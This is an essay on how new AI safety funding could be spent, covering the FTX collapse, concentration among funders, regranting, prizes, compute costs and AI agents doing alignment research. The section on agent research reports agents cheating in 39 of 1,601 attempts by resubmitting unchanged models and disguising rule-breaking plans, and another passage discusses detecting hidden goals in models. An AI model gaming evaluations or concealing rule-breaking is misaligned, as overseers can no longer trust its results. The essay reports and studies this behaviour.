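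FTX lent more than half of its $16 billion in deposits to a sister company, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Williams in *FTX Collapse Imperils Philanthropic Research Funding*. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022 (Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). In their statement, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues said the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants.

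Some grantees learned of FTX's collapse online. Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development?* reports that the Rajalakshmi Children Foundation, an Indian group that had expected several years of support for gifted children's education, read the news on the Effective Altruism Forum and had heard nothing from the fund. PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding* reports that Korbinian Kettnaker had to leave a PhD programme at Cambridge when he lost his funding.

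Grantees who had already been paid also risked losing the money, because a bankruptcy court can order the recipients of a company's past gifts to return them so that creditors recover more of their losses. Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) found academics trying to return the money before anyone ordered them to. A reserve usually protects an organisation when it loses a donor, but organisations could not safely spend reserves that had come from FTX.

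Open Philanthropy offered help within a week. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* invited applications from people whose grants had not arrived, and Open Philanthropy also considered people who wanted to set money aside for FTX's creditors or depositors. It did not guarantee funding and judged these applications by the same standard as any others. It eventually recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers, in addition to separate grants to organisations. At the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant size that year, this would have supported about 20 people.

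There seems to be no count of the people who had left jobs for projects that then lost their funding. Regrantors alone had made more than 30 grants for training or career changes by June. Someone in Leach's position, who gave up a job offer because of a grant, could lose the grant in November with no way to get the offer back. Organisations can shrink and recover, but a person who has been through this once may refuse the next grant, even from a good donor.

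### Why the bar rose

When FTX's money disappeared, the people and projects it had drawn in turned to the remaining funders. This was one reason Open Philanthropy raised its funding bar. Another, according to Open Philanthropy's *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, was that the longtermist community had been growing anyway.

The production function gives a rough estimate of the size of this effect. If a boom increases the number of experienced people by 20% and funding then returns to its original level, the last dollar is worth 14% more than before the boom, because the same money has to support more people. If funding falls to 80% of its original level, the last dollar is worth a third more. A funder that wants its last dollar to be used equally well every year must therefore set a higher bar after the boom, and will reject some people it would have funded before.

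Commenters on Open Philanthropy's statement disagreed about how to respond. One wanted it to spend considerably more for about a year, because good projects might otherwise close before they found another funder. Another replied that some FTX grants had not been worth making, that keeping weak projects alive through a long downturn would be wasteful, and that three months of pay would help their staff move on. A further suggestion was to ask the fund's former team which grants it valued most and start with those, since the team had already done much of the evaluation. A funder could combine these ideas by rescuing the best projects and paying for an orderly end to the rest. That would be expensive if many projects failed at once, so a funder would need to set money aside for it during the boom.

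### How lab-derived money differs

| | FTX's money | Lab-derived money |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A company whose leaders committed fraud | Equity in companies with real revenue |
| Donors | Mainly one man, plus three colleagues | Anthropic's seven co-founders, about half its staff and its Public Benefit Fund, and the OpenAI Foundation |
| Concentration | One company | Two companies in the same industry |
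| After a crash | Unpaid grants failed and paid ones were at risk | Future gifts would shrink, but recipients would keep past ones |

The most important difference is that the money comes from a lawful source. Kaufman noted that nobody could claw back past donations. Unlike FTX grantees, charities could therefore rely on their reserves if Anthropic's shares collapsed. They would also have more warning, because anyone can watch the price of a listed share, while FTX failed within days.

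The sums are also much larger. The Anthropic founders' pledges, together with the employees' shares and their matches, are worth about $178 billion. After an 80% fall they would still be worth about $36 billion, more than Bankman-Fried and Wang were thought to own at the time of MacAskill's essay. But organisations that had grown to fit the higher figure would still have to cut staff, as FTX's grantees did.

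Having many donors gives less protection than it seems to, because hundreds of employees who hold the same stock would all lose wealth at once if its price fell. Transformer reported in March 2026 that would-be buyers were struggling to find Anthropic employees willing to sell, which suggests that many of them keep most of their wealth in the company. Donors could reduce this risk by selling shares as soon as they are allowed to and putting the proceeds into a donor-advised fund. They can't take that money back, although they can delay passing it on.

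A crash in AI shares could also remove two things that limited the damage in 2022. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, so it could step in even though its assets had fallen. But its main donors were early investors in Anthropic, so a crash would reduce the value of that stake, and a general fall in technology shares would probably reduce the rest of their wealth too. AI companies short of money might also cut their own safety teams, leaving researchers who lost grants to compete with laid-off staff for jobs.

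Anthropic's founders can also revoke their pledges even if the share price rises, whereas the Future Fund had at least promised specific sums to specific people. A research group can limit its exposure by hiring permanent staff only when it has the cash for their salaries, and by telling recruits who are leaving other jobs how many months that cash will last.

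## New foundations, regranting and prizes

A research group can also protect itself against losing a funder by having several. FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, secured more than $30 million in 2025 from funders including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Many groups have had fewer funders to choose from. Around the beginning of 2025, a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* that more than half of the field's philanthropic money came from Good Ventures, which had recently stopped funding several kinds of work. If a group loses a funder that provided 80% of its income, its other donors have to give five times as much to make up the difference.

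Concentrated funding also limits how much money the field can absorb, because a project that the main funder's staff overlook may get nothing, even if the funder has money left. New funders could find such projects, but they could also support bad ones that other funders had rightly refused.

### Who makes the decisions

In the November edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Economists measure concentration by squaring each funder's share and adding up the squares. Dividing 1 by the result gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be equally concentrated. By this measure, the field had the equivalent of 1.8 funders in 2025 and has three in 2026. These are the main funders that have entered or grown:

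| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Stated aims in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | Independent testing, industry standards, foundational research |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Designing giving strategies for major donors |
| Astralis Foundation | not published | $100 million | Safety work and international co-operation in Asia and Europe |
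| Macroscopic | $30 million | up to $100 million | Preventing misuse, AI welfare, co-operation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Reducing the risk of human extinction, partly by restricting AI |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million | Whatever its donors and evaluators favour |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Filling urgent gaps quickly |
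| GTR AI Safety Fund | not published | $10 million | Individuals and young organisations |

Some of these sums are doubtful. The August edition put Longview's 2026 figure at $350 million, and Macroscopic's $100 million covers all its causes, including animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation has described its aims for model safety, but by November it had not listed the AI resilience grants, worth at least $130 million, that it was finalising in June. According to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, the foundation's life sciences programme had announced its first $100 million of grants in April. Safety groups have no way to apply to the foundation.

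The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have arrived. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, and its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has one full-time employee. Nobody appears to have founded a large AI safety funder in the weeks since Anthropic's listing, though most of the company's employees still can't sell their shares.

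Some of the new money can't reach the groups best suited to it. The OpenAI Foundation wants to pay for independent testing, which is METR's speciality, but METR would probably refuse this money, as it refuses money from AI companies. The foundation could instead take over funding groups that have no such rule, so that a donor without ties to AI companies has more money for METR. That works only while there are enough such donors. Astralis is one candidate, since it takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

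The table also makes the funders look more independent than they are. Dustin Moskovitz is contributing $29 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is contributing $34 million. Both also support Lightcone Commons. Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates projects for Lightcone Commons, and the founder of the Tactical Opportunities Fund advises Schmidt Sciences on AI safety. Many other donors rely on the same few advisers, a shortage Muehlhauser described in *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. However, a shared donor matters less than a shared adviser, because the same donor's grants can be recommended by different people. For example, when Moskovitz gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, people outside Coefficient Giving recommend the grants.

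### What independent judgement adds

Suppose each of five funders misses a good project 40% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it only 1% of the time, because 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01. If their errors are identical, all five will miss it 40% of the time. If they follow a common adviser in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest, all five will miss it about a fifth of the time.

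Adding a second independent funder helps most, cutting the share of missed projects from 40% to 16%, while adding a fifth cuts it only from 2.6% to 1%. A few funders who really disagree with one another are therefore worth more than dozens who consult the same people.

But independent funders also make it easier for a harmful project to find money, because only the most optimistic funder has to approve it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If each funder mistakenly approves a harmful project 10% of the time, at least one of five will approve it 41% of the time, and at least one of 20 will approve it 88% of the time. The table below compares possible rules, again assuming that errors are independent.

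| Rule | Good projects funded | Harmful projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| One funder decides alone | 60% | 10% |
| Any one of five can fund | 99% | 41% |
| Two of five must agree | 91% | 8% |
| Three of five must agree | 68% | 1% |

Requiring two of five funders to agree on a project keeps most of the benefit of having five, and does less harm than letting any one of them approve it alone. It also takes more staff time, so it suits projects that could do serious damage, such as experiments that might spread dangerous knowledge. A student's research stipend can do little harm, so one optimistic funder is enough to approve it.

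Having many funders creates extra work for applicants. *We're building grantmaking.ai* says that applicants answer the same questions on five slightly different forms, while outsiders can't tell whether a project has all the money it needs or will run out within months. Grantmaking.ai is meant to address this with a shared public database of projects. In its first funding round, it gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants.

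### Regranting

Manifund has given regranting budgets to people in AI safety every year since 2023. These regrantors look for projects and decide which to fund, while Manifund handles the legal work and payments. Regrantors who choose well can get more money on top of their starting budget. Donors can fund the programme as a whole or a particular regrantor, and Manifund asks for 5% towards its own costs. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*.

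Regranting is supposed to find projects that professional grantmakers don't know about or would consider too small. In 2023, for example, one regrantor gave Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness, $7,200 so that he could spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of a Claude model at Anthropic's request. Another regrantor gave $190,000 to the project that produced WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that Ren and colleagues later included in their study of safetywashing.

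Manifund's most highly valued grant is the $143,000 that four regrantors gave to Timaeus, a new research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund treats the money as if it had bought shares. It calculates that the stake would now be worth $7.6 million, based on Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution. That is more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting in total. But this estimate is based on what another funder was willing to pay, not on what the research achieved, so it is too high if Coefficient Giving overpaid. Timaeus might also have found its first funding elsewhere. Manifund was raising money when it published these successes, so it had little reason to dwell on failures.

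Manifund argues that regranting is easier to expand than a foundation because finding more regrantors takes less management than hiring staff. That is true for small sums, but at about $150,000 per regrantor, placing $1 billion a year would take about 6,500 people, several times the staff of all dedicated AI safety organisations. Larger budgets would reduce that number, but regrantors may be slow to spend them, as more than half of the Future Fund's regrantors had made no grants after four months. Regranting can therefore absorb only a small part of a surge directly. It adds more to the field's capacity by funding new groups that larger funders can expand a few years later.

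### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure

The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines fast small grants with a slower main round. Applicants first ask for a Speculation Grant. About 40 people, each with a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, can approve these grants, and a successful applicant is guaranteed a place in the main round. More than 95% of the applications the fund evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant, so these 40 people do most of the first screening.

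In the main round, part-time recommenders estimate the value of giving each additional dollar to each applicant. Software uses these estimates to calculate how each recommender would divide a budget. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their estimates, and the donors decide how much weight to give each recommender. One enthusiastic recommender can secure a grant even if the others see little value in it. This helps unusual projects but also gives more power to the most optimistic recommender.

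The fund expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million across 115 grants. That is about $5.3 million for each of its 12 recommenders. If they worked for two months, each placed money at an annual rate of about $32 million, close to what Muehlhauser expects of a new full-time grantmaker. They could do this partly because they only had to judge applications, while 10 staff ran the process.

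Ethan Ashkie, chief executive of the company that runs the round, admitted that it had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some applications they had recommended did not go ahead. The company had asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 contested grants. Such a panel can restrain an overly optimistic recommender, but it takes up the time of senior people elsewhere in the field.

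Lightcone Commons uses a similar method but tries to be quicker. It has 15 part-time evaluators, charges donors a 5% fee, and hopes to hold a round every month. Some people can also make grants immediately, and the next round pays them back if it supports the same project. Lightcone Commons expects its first round to distribute about $45 million, up from the $15 million to $25 million it originally planned. By November it had published no list of grants, so outsiders couldn't yet judge whether the extra money had lowered its standards.

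### Pooled funds and standard terms

Donors who don't want to choose projects or evaluators can give to a pooled fund, whose managers make all the decisions. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, according to Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. That is about $690 per donor, far too little to justify each of them investigating where to give. Longview is closing this fund, but it runs others for larger donors.

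Rich donors may want pooled funds too. In the debate that Asterisk published, Rob Reich said that wealthy people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend their money within their lifetimes and avoid employing a large staff, but can usually achieve only two of the three. Donors who give through a pooled fund can use its staff instead of hiring their own. But pooling reduces independent judgement, because a hundred Anthropic employees who pay into the same fund add only one decision-maker.

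Pooling also doesn't guarantee that a fund will last. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists contributed to an AI Safety Fund of over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund began in 2023, the organisation that first managed it closed in 2025, and it now appears to be winding down. A few specialised funds with secure budgets would be more useful than a single fund for everybody. In its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving is offering money to people who start global health funds that could each place $100 million or more from other donors. It could make the same offer in AI safety, provided that the new managers were free to disagree with it.

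Accelerators save staff time by offering everyone the same terms. Y Combinator, which funds technology start-ups, selects fewer than 1% of applicants using a form and a short interview. Each batch has 250 to 300 companies, which all get the same $500,000 deal, go through the same programme and then pitch to investors. BlueDot Impact runs a much smaller version for AI safety and biosecurity. Participants spend five days in San Francisco, and BlueDot can give up to $200,000 to those whose plans it backs. The first 50 participants have raised more than $10 million from other sources.

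A batch on Y Combinator's scale, with 300 organisations receiving $500,000 each, would absorb $150 million. But with two founders per organisation, it would need 600 people, equal to over 40% of the roughly 1,400 staff in the field's dedicated organisations. Weak start-ups also eventually run out of customers and investors, whereas a weak non-profit can continue as long as one funder keeps paying. Standard terms make the first grant quick, but an experienced grantmaker still has to decide whether to award a second.

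### Prizes and purchase commitments

Pull mechanisms save grantmakers more time, because the funder promises to pay for a result without choosing who produces it. With a prize, the funder describes the result, announces a sum and a judge, and pays the first or best team to succeed.

The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million to the first private team that could fly a three-person craft to space twice within two weeks. Peter Diamandis launched it in 1996, and SpaceShipOne won in 2004. By then 26 teams from seven countries had spent more than $100 million.

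Supporters point out that the prize attracted ten times its value in spending. But if every team had an equal chance of winning, the prize was worth only about $385,000 to each, while the average team spent roughly $4 million. The teams must have wanted something more, such as fame or a future business in space travel. Many AI safety results offer neither. The 25 losing teams also spent years on the problem, and a field short of experienced researchers can't easily spare that many teams. So a prize can relieve the shortage of grantmakers while worsening the shortage of researchers.

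An advance market commitment pays for a quantity of a product instead of the first success. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers that met set standards would be paid extra for their early doses and would then supply later doses cheaply. By 2020, three vaccines had qualified and more than 150 million children had received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Poor countries later paid $2 to $3 a dose, compared with $50 to $100 in rich ones.

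This is an impressive result, but the donors' product was easy to specify. Companies already sold a pneumococcal vaccine in rich countries, and regulators knew how to test one. Nan Ransohoff later used the same idea for carbon removal, launching a commitment to buy $925 million of it by 2030. Carbon removal is also easy to specify because buyers can count tonnes, whereas AI safety has no comparable unit.

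To use either mechanism in AI safety, a funder has to describe the result in advance in a way that is hard to game. These examples show how difficult that is:

| Result | Can a funder define it in advance? | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| A computer-checked proof that software meets a safety requirement | Yes | By proving a requirement too weak to matter |
| A way around a model's safeguards | Yes | By submitting many versions of one trick |
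| A method that finds hidden goals in AI models | Partly | By tuning it to the organisers' test models |
| A way to align systems more capable than people | No | By persuading the judges |

In a prize for finding hidden goals, the organisers could train ten models, toss a coin for each to decide whether it gets a secret goal, and ask entrants which models have one. An entrant who guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so among 1,000 guessing entrants there is a 62% chance that at least one does. With 20 models, that chance falls to about 0.1%. The organisers can therefore easily rule out luck by using more models, but it is much harder to know whether a method that finds planted goals would also find goals that arose by accident during training.

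The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which frontier AI companies check one another for security risks under independent supervision. A judge can easily tell whether an inspection took place, but needs expertise to tell whether it was thorough. The sum is tiny for a company worth $1.5 trillion, so the prize will probably have to work through prestige or by paying the outside supervisors.

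Funders can reward good work after it appears, which saves them from defining results in advance. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that let people correct them, has paid $75,000 in such prizes this year. Researchers still need a salary while they work, so retrospective prizes are most useful to people who already have a job, or to organisations that can borrow against a good chance of winning.

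For standard services, purchase commitments look more promising. A funder could promise to pay part of the price of the first 200 security audits that meet a published standard, which would give new auditing firms a reason to hire before they had customers. Anthropic set up its Public Benefit Fund as a company it owns, not a charity, so that it can switch between forms of giving. That structure could make such purchases easier, but auditors that wanted to be independent of Anthropic would need a different buyer.

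A donor can commit a large sum to a prize with few staff, but the prize pays out only if someone wins it. The Google Lunar XPRIZE expired without a winner after its teams had invested more than $420 million. A donor who expects powerful AI within five years therefore can't count a $1 billion prize as $1 billion of safety work, and should set an early deadline so that unclaimed money can still fund something else.

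## Buying computing power and AI research labour

Prizes still need researchers to compete for them, but computing power seems to avoid the shortage of people, because cloud companies rent chips to anyone who pays and AI agents can now do part of the research. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, for example by writing code, running an experiment and deciding what to try next. If donors could buy good research by the hour, money could replace experienced people much more easily than in the production function.

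### Ways to pay for computing power

AI researchers mostly use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Nvidia's H100 is a common yardstick for prices, although newer chips are faster. An H100 cost $25,000 to $35,000 in July, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), and its owner also needs a server, electricity and technicians. Renting one cost $2.95 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

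At that rate, a $30,000 chip costs as much as 14 months of continuous rental. But few research groups use their chips continuously. A group that used them 30% of the time would need almost four years to break even, so buying makes most sense for a cluster that many groups share.

AI companies and cloud providers also give researchers credits to spend on their services. Credits cost the company less than their face value if its chips would otherwise stand idle. But researchers can spend them only with that company, and lose them if it ends the scheme.

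Researchers can also pay to use a finished model. Companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million tokens it reads and $50 per million it writes, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Willison, *GPT‑6 Astra*, 2026). This kind of access lets researchers test how a model behaves, but not examine its inner workings.

### What $100 million buys

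At a round price of $2.50 per H100-hour, $100 million buys 40 million hours, enough to run about 4,600 H100s for a year. Actual prices this autumn were higher. The October figures below come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Chip and type of price | Price per hour | Hours for $100 million | Chips for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, completed rentals, October | $2.74 | 36 million | 4,200 |
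| H100, estimated price, late November | $2.95 | 34 million | 3,900 |
| H100, median advertised price, October | $3.53 | 28 million | 3,200 |
| B200, a newer chip, late November | $9.52 | 11 million | 1,200 |

Any of these purchases would be large for the AI safety field. In its early years, the cluster that the Center for AI Safety lends to outside researchers had 256 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with £15 million for research grants, offered up to £5 million in credits from Amazon's cloud business. The $24,000 that MATS gives each fellow for computing power would rent one H100 for about 11 months.

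However, $100 million is a small budget by the standards of AI companies. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026). Renting that many H100s for a year would cost about $2.6 billion at the late November price. The same number of B200s would cost $8.3 billion, slightly more than the highest estimate of what new donors might give AI safety in a year.

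Dedicated AI safety organisations have perhaps 750 technical staff, if the 2025 count of 600 grew by 25%. Running eight H100s all year for each of them would cost about $155 million. The field could therefore spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computing power for its current researchers, but it could spend several billion only if it ran experiments on the scale of a frontier company's.

A safety funder may have to sign a contract for chips months ahead, because cloud companies do not always have any to rent. In early 2026 they had no on-demand capacity left for any type of GPU, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and the hourly price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, but EconoTimes's price estimate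 for the H100 rose by 2.1% in the week to 28 November.

The AI safety field buys too little computing power to raise its price much. Another 4,000 chips would hardly affect a market in which one company uses 100,000 for a single model. By contrast, when funders compete for research supervisors, much of the extra money goes into higher pay for the same people.

### Which research needs many chips

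Policy research and most theory need little computing power. Evaluators who test finished models mainly pay for model use. Researchers who work on small models also need few chips. In the largest recent experiment with AI agents, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the agents proposed 1,601 training methods and usually tested each by training a model for about half an hour on one H200, a successor to the H100. At November's price of $6.88 an hour, training for half an hour per method would cost about $5,500 in total.

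Experiments on large models cost far more. To test whether a safety fix survives further training, researchers have to pay for that training, which Chen and colleagues did not attempt. They also expect some failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time, so researchers would need many long runs to observe those failures reliably. Interpretability researchers need several chips at once just to load a large model. A bigger computing budget would make the most difference to researchers doing such work, provided they already have a question worth a large experiment.

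### What AI agents have achieved

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This is a proxy for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A method scores 0% if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher and 100% if it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that human researchers reached 23% in seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% in five. The agents' 800 hours of work cost $18,000, or about $22 an hour.

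In the broader August experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, wrote the code and trained the models. A separate program then scored each trained model, and the agents read one another's results before trying again.

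Chen and colleagues scored each training method by how much of the gap it closed between the model's starting performance and perfect performance. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks by taking the geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark, however much it improves on the others. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

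The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then compared these methods with ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours each. The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

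The comparison favoured the agents, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct contest. More surprisingly, agents did no better starting from a researcher's idea than choosing their own direction, in 30 runs of each kind. A lack of advice from experienced people may not limit progress on problems with a clear score.

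In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the audit covered only the same ten failures.

The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours on each of the ten failures would cost less than $10,000, so doing the same for a thousand other failures would cost about $1 million. At these prices, funders would run out of well-defined problems long before they had spent their money.

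### Choosing problems and checking results

Wen and colleagues write that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. AI agents could help pursue them, but someone still has to pick the directions worth pursuing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models judge this using *TASTE*, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals written by Claude and scored by experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

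Even 60% is weak evidence of good judgement. Someone who tossed a coin for each of 92 pairs would match the researchers at least that often about 4% of the time, and Baig and colleagues tested several models, which made it more likely that one would score this well by chance. But the test is also limited as evidence of poor judgement, because researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time at first. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements made with strong confidence. It reached 77% when Baig and colleagues also dropped pairs of proposals with similar scores.

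A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the models, unlike the researchers, did not discuss the proposals with a partner. Baig and colleagues accepted that the researchers had worked in pairs, but replied that reasoning models can use extra thinking time instead. Another commenter calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion. The models may therefore be closer to human judgement than the scores suggest, partly because human judgement of proposals is also unreliable.

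Checking finished research may be harder still. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps to align the next. They argue that the plan could fail for reasons other than AI sabotage or the lack of a solution. Much alignment research involves judgements that experiments can't settle quickly. If agents make the same subtle mistakes throughout, people and other agents may overlook them, and developers could release a dangerous system believing it to be safe.

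The August experiment isn't evidence against this argument, because the researchers used benchmarks to judge which methods worked. Even with benchmarks, agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in some they disguised plans that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues used a second AI to look for cheating and warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

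Supervision could limit spending on agents, as it limits fellowships. Suppose each agent keeps one H200 busy, so that an hour of its work costs about $11 including the chip. Then $100 million pays for about 1,050 agents working day and night for a year. If each agent needs three hours a week from an experienced researcher, and each researcher can spare 15 hours a week, the agents need 210 supervisors, twice the number of mentors in a MATS cohort. If better agents needed only half an hour a week, 35 supervisors would be enough.

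Agents could also make checking easier. *Can we safely automate alignment research* recommends using them for experiments that test and improve ways of evaluating other research. A funder could, for example, pay for agents to plant errors in hundreds of safety papers and measure which review methods find them. People would still have to decide whether the planted errors resemble those agents make by accident.

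### Side effects and limits of access

Tools that speed up safety research can also speed up AI companies' other research. The first commenter to raise this objection to *TASTE* said it was almost the same as a test of general research judgement, which Anthropic could use to improve its models. Baig and colleagues replied that companies will improve research judgement on easily measured problems anyway, whereas *TASTE* covers safety questions that are hard to measure, but they conceded that such skills may transfer more easily in future. The objection is strongest for published benchmarks and agent software, which anyone can reuse. It is weaker for chip time, because a company with 100,000 chips gains little from an outside group's experiments on small models.

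Some of the money would also return to the companies whose shares it came from. An Anthropic employee might give stock to a charity that sells it and then pays Anthropic to use Claude. The company may earn little from this, because providing AI costs more than customers pay for it, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026). A bigger problem is that groups that evaluate AI companies would depend on those companies for a tool they use every day. They can reduce that dependence by running open models on rented chips, but the agents would be weaker.

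Money also can't guarantee access to AI companies' models. Only Anthropic could let researchers retrain an early version of Opus 4.8. An outside group with $100 million for computing power could repeat the experiments on small open models, but not on that version of Opus. Funders who want independent research on the most capable systems therefore need the companies' permission, which they can refuse, as well as chips.

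Chips also lose value as better ones appear. A B200 already rents for more than three times as much as an H100. But H100 rental prices rose by almost 40% in the five months to March 2026, so owners of older chips did well when supply was short. If the surplus that The Information described lasts, the oldest chips will probably lose value first. A funder who rents by the year avoids most of that risk.

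### Waiting for better AI labour

AI labour is improving and getting cheaper so quickly that a donor might do more good by saving money to buy it later. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that the average price companies pay per token fell by 41% between March and September. If prices fell at that rate for a full year, a dollar would buy nearly three times as many tokens at the end as at the start.

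Waiting is a mistake if powerful AI arrives first. Under the earlier assumptions of a 5% return on savings and no value from grants made after that point, a dollar saved for one year has these expected values, compared with 1 for a dollar spent now:

| Research a dollar buys next year | 10% chance that powerful AI arrives | 20% chance | 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
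| 50% more | 1.42 | 1.26 | 0.95 |
| Three times as much | 2.84 | 2.52 | 1.89 |

With a 20% chance, waiting is better if a dollar buys at least 19% more research next year. Recent price cuts easily exceed that, but they overstate the gain in research per dollar. Phillips attributes the fall in prices partly to cheaper open models, while GPT-6 Astra launched in September at the same price as Claude Fable 5. The cost of renting chips rose over the year, which makes experiments more expensive. Cheaper tokens also don't help if people can't check the additional results.

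The table treats each year's research as separate, but this year's results can save next year's researchers from repeating failed experiments. If donors all wait, they might also try to spend at the same time, when AI companies most want the chips for themselves. The shortage of early 2026 shows how little spare capacity may remain then. The companies also might not sell access to their best models.

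Donors who keep their savings in AI shares face another risk. The price war that makes AI labour cheaper also reduces AI companies' profits, and Phillips reports a sharp sell-off in AI stocks this year. Employees who wait for cheap agents could have much less money to spend on them.

The argument for waiting is therefore strongest for routine work by agents, and weakest for the things that make that work useful, such as good benchmarks and people who can judge the results. Chen and colleagues found that when agents trained a model against only one benchmark, they did not produce a fix that worked more generally. A donor who saves $1 billion to spend on agents in 2029 could waste much of it if nobody has built varied tests by then.

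## Political and advocacy spending

Political campaigns can spend large sums without waiting for better benchmarks or more research supervisors. A group that wants to help a candidate can hire existing pollsters, advertising agencies and consultants, and can buy television time within days. It needs a few people who understand AI policy to choose which candidates to support, but hardly any AI researchers.

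MAGA Inc., a committee that supports President Trump, spent more than $170 million in the last three weeks before the 2026 midterm elections, according to *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks of the Midterms* (Greenwood, 2026). That is almost half of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in all of 2025. Groups other than the candidates' campaigns spent about $4 billion on the 2026 House and Senate races, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), which uses official filings.

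Even politics could not easily absorb the new money if it reached the highest estimate, $8 billion a year. Donors would have $16 billion for each two-year election cycle, four times what all outside groups spent on the current one. Advertising prices would rise long before donors had spent it all. But a tenth of that amount, $1.6 billion per cycle, would make AI one of the best-funded causes in American politics.

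### What US law allows

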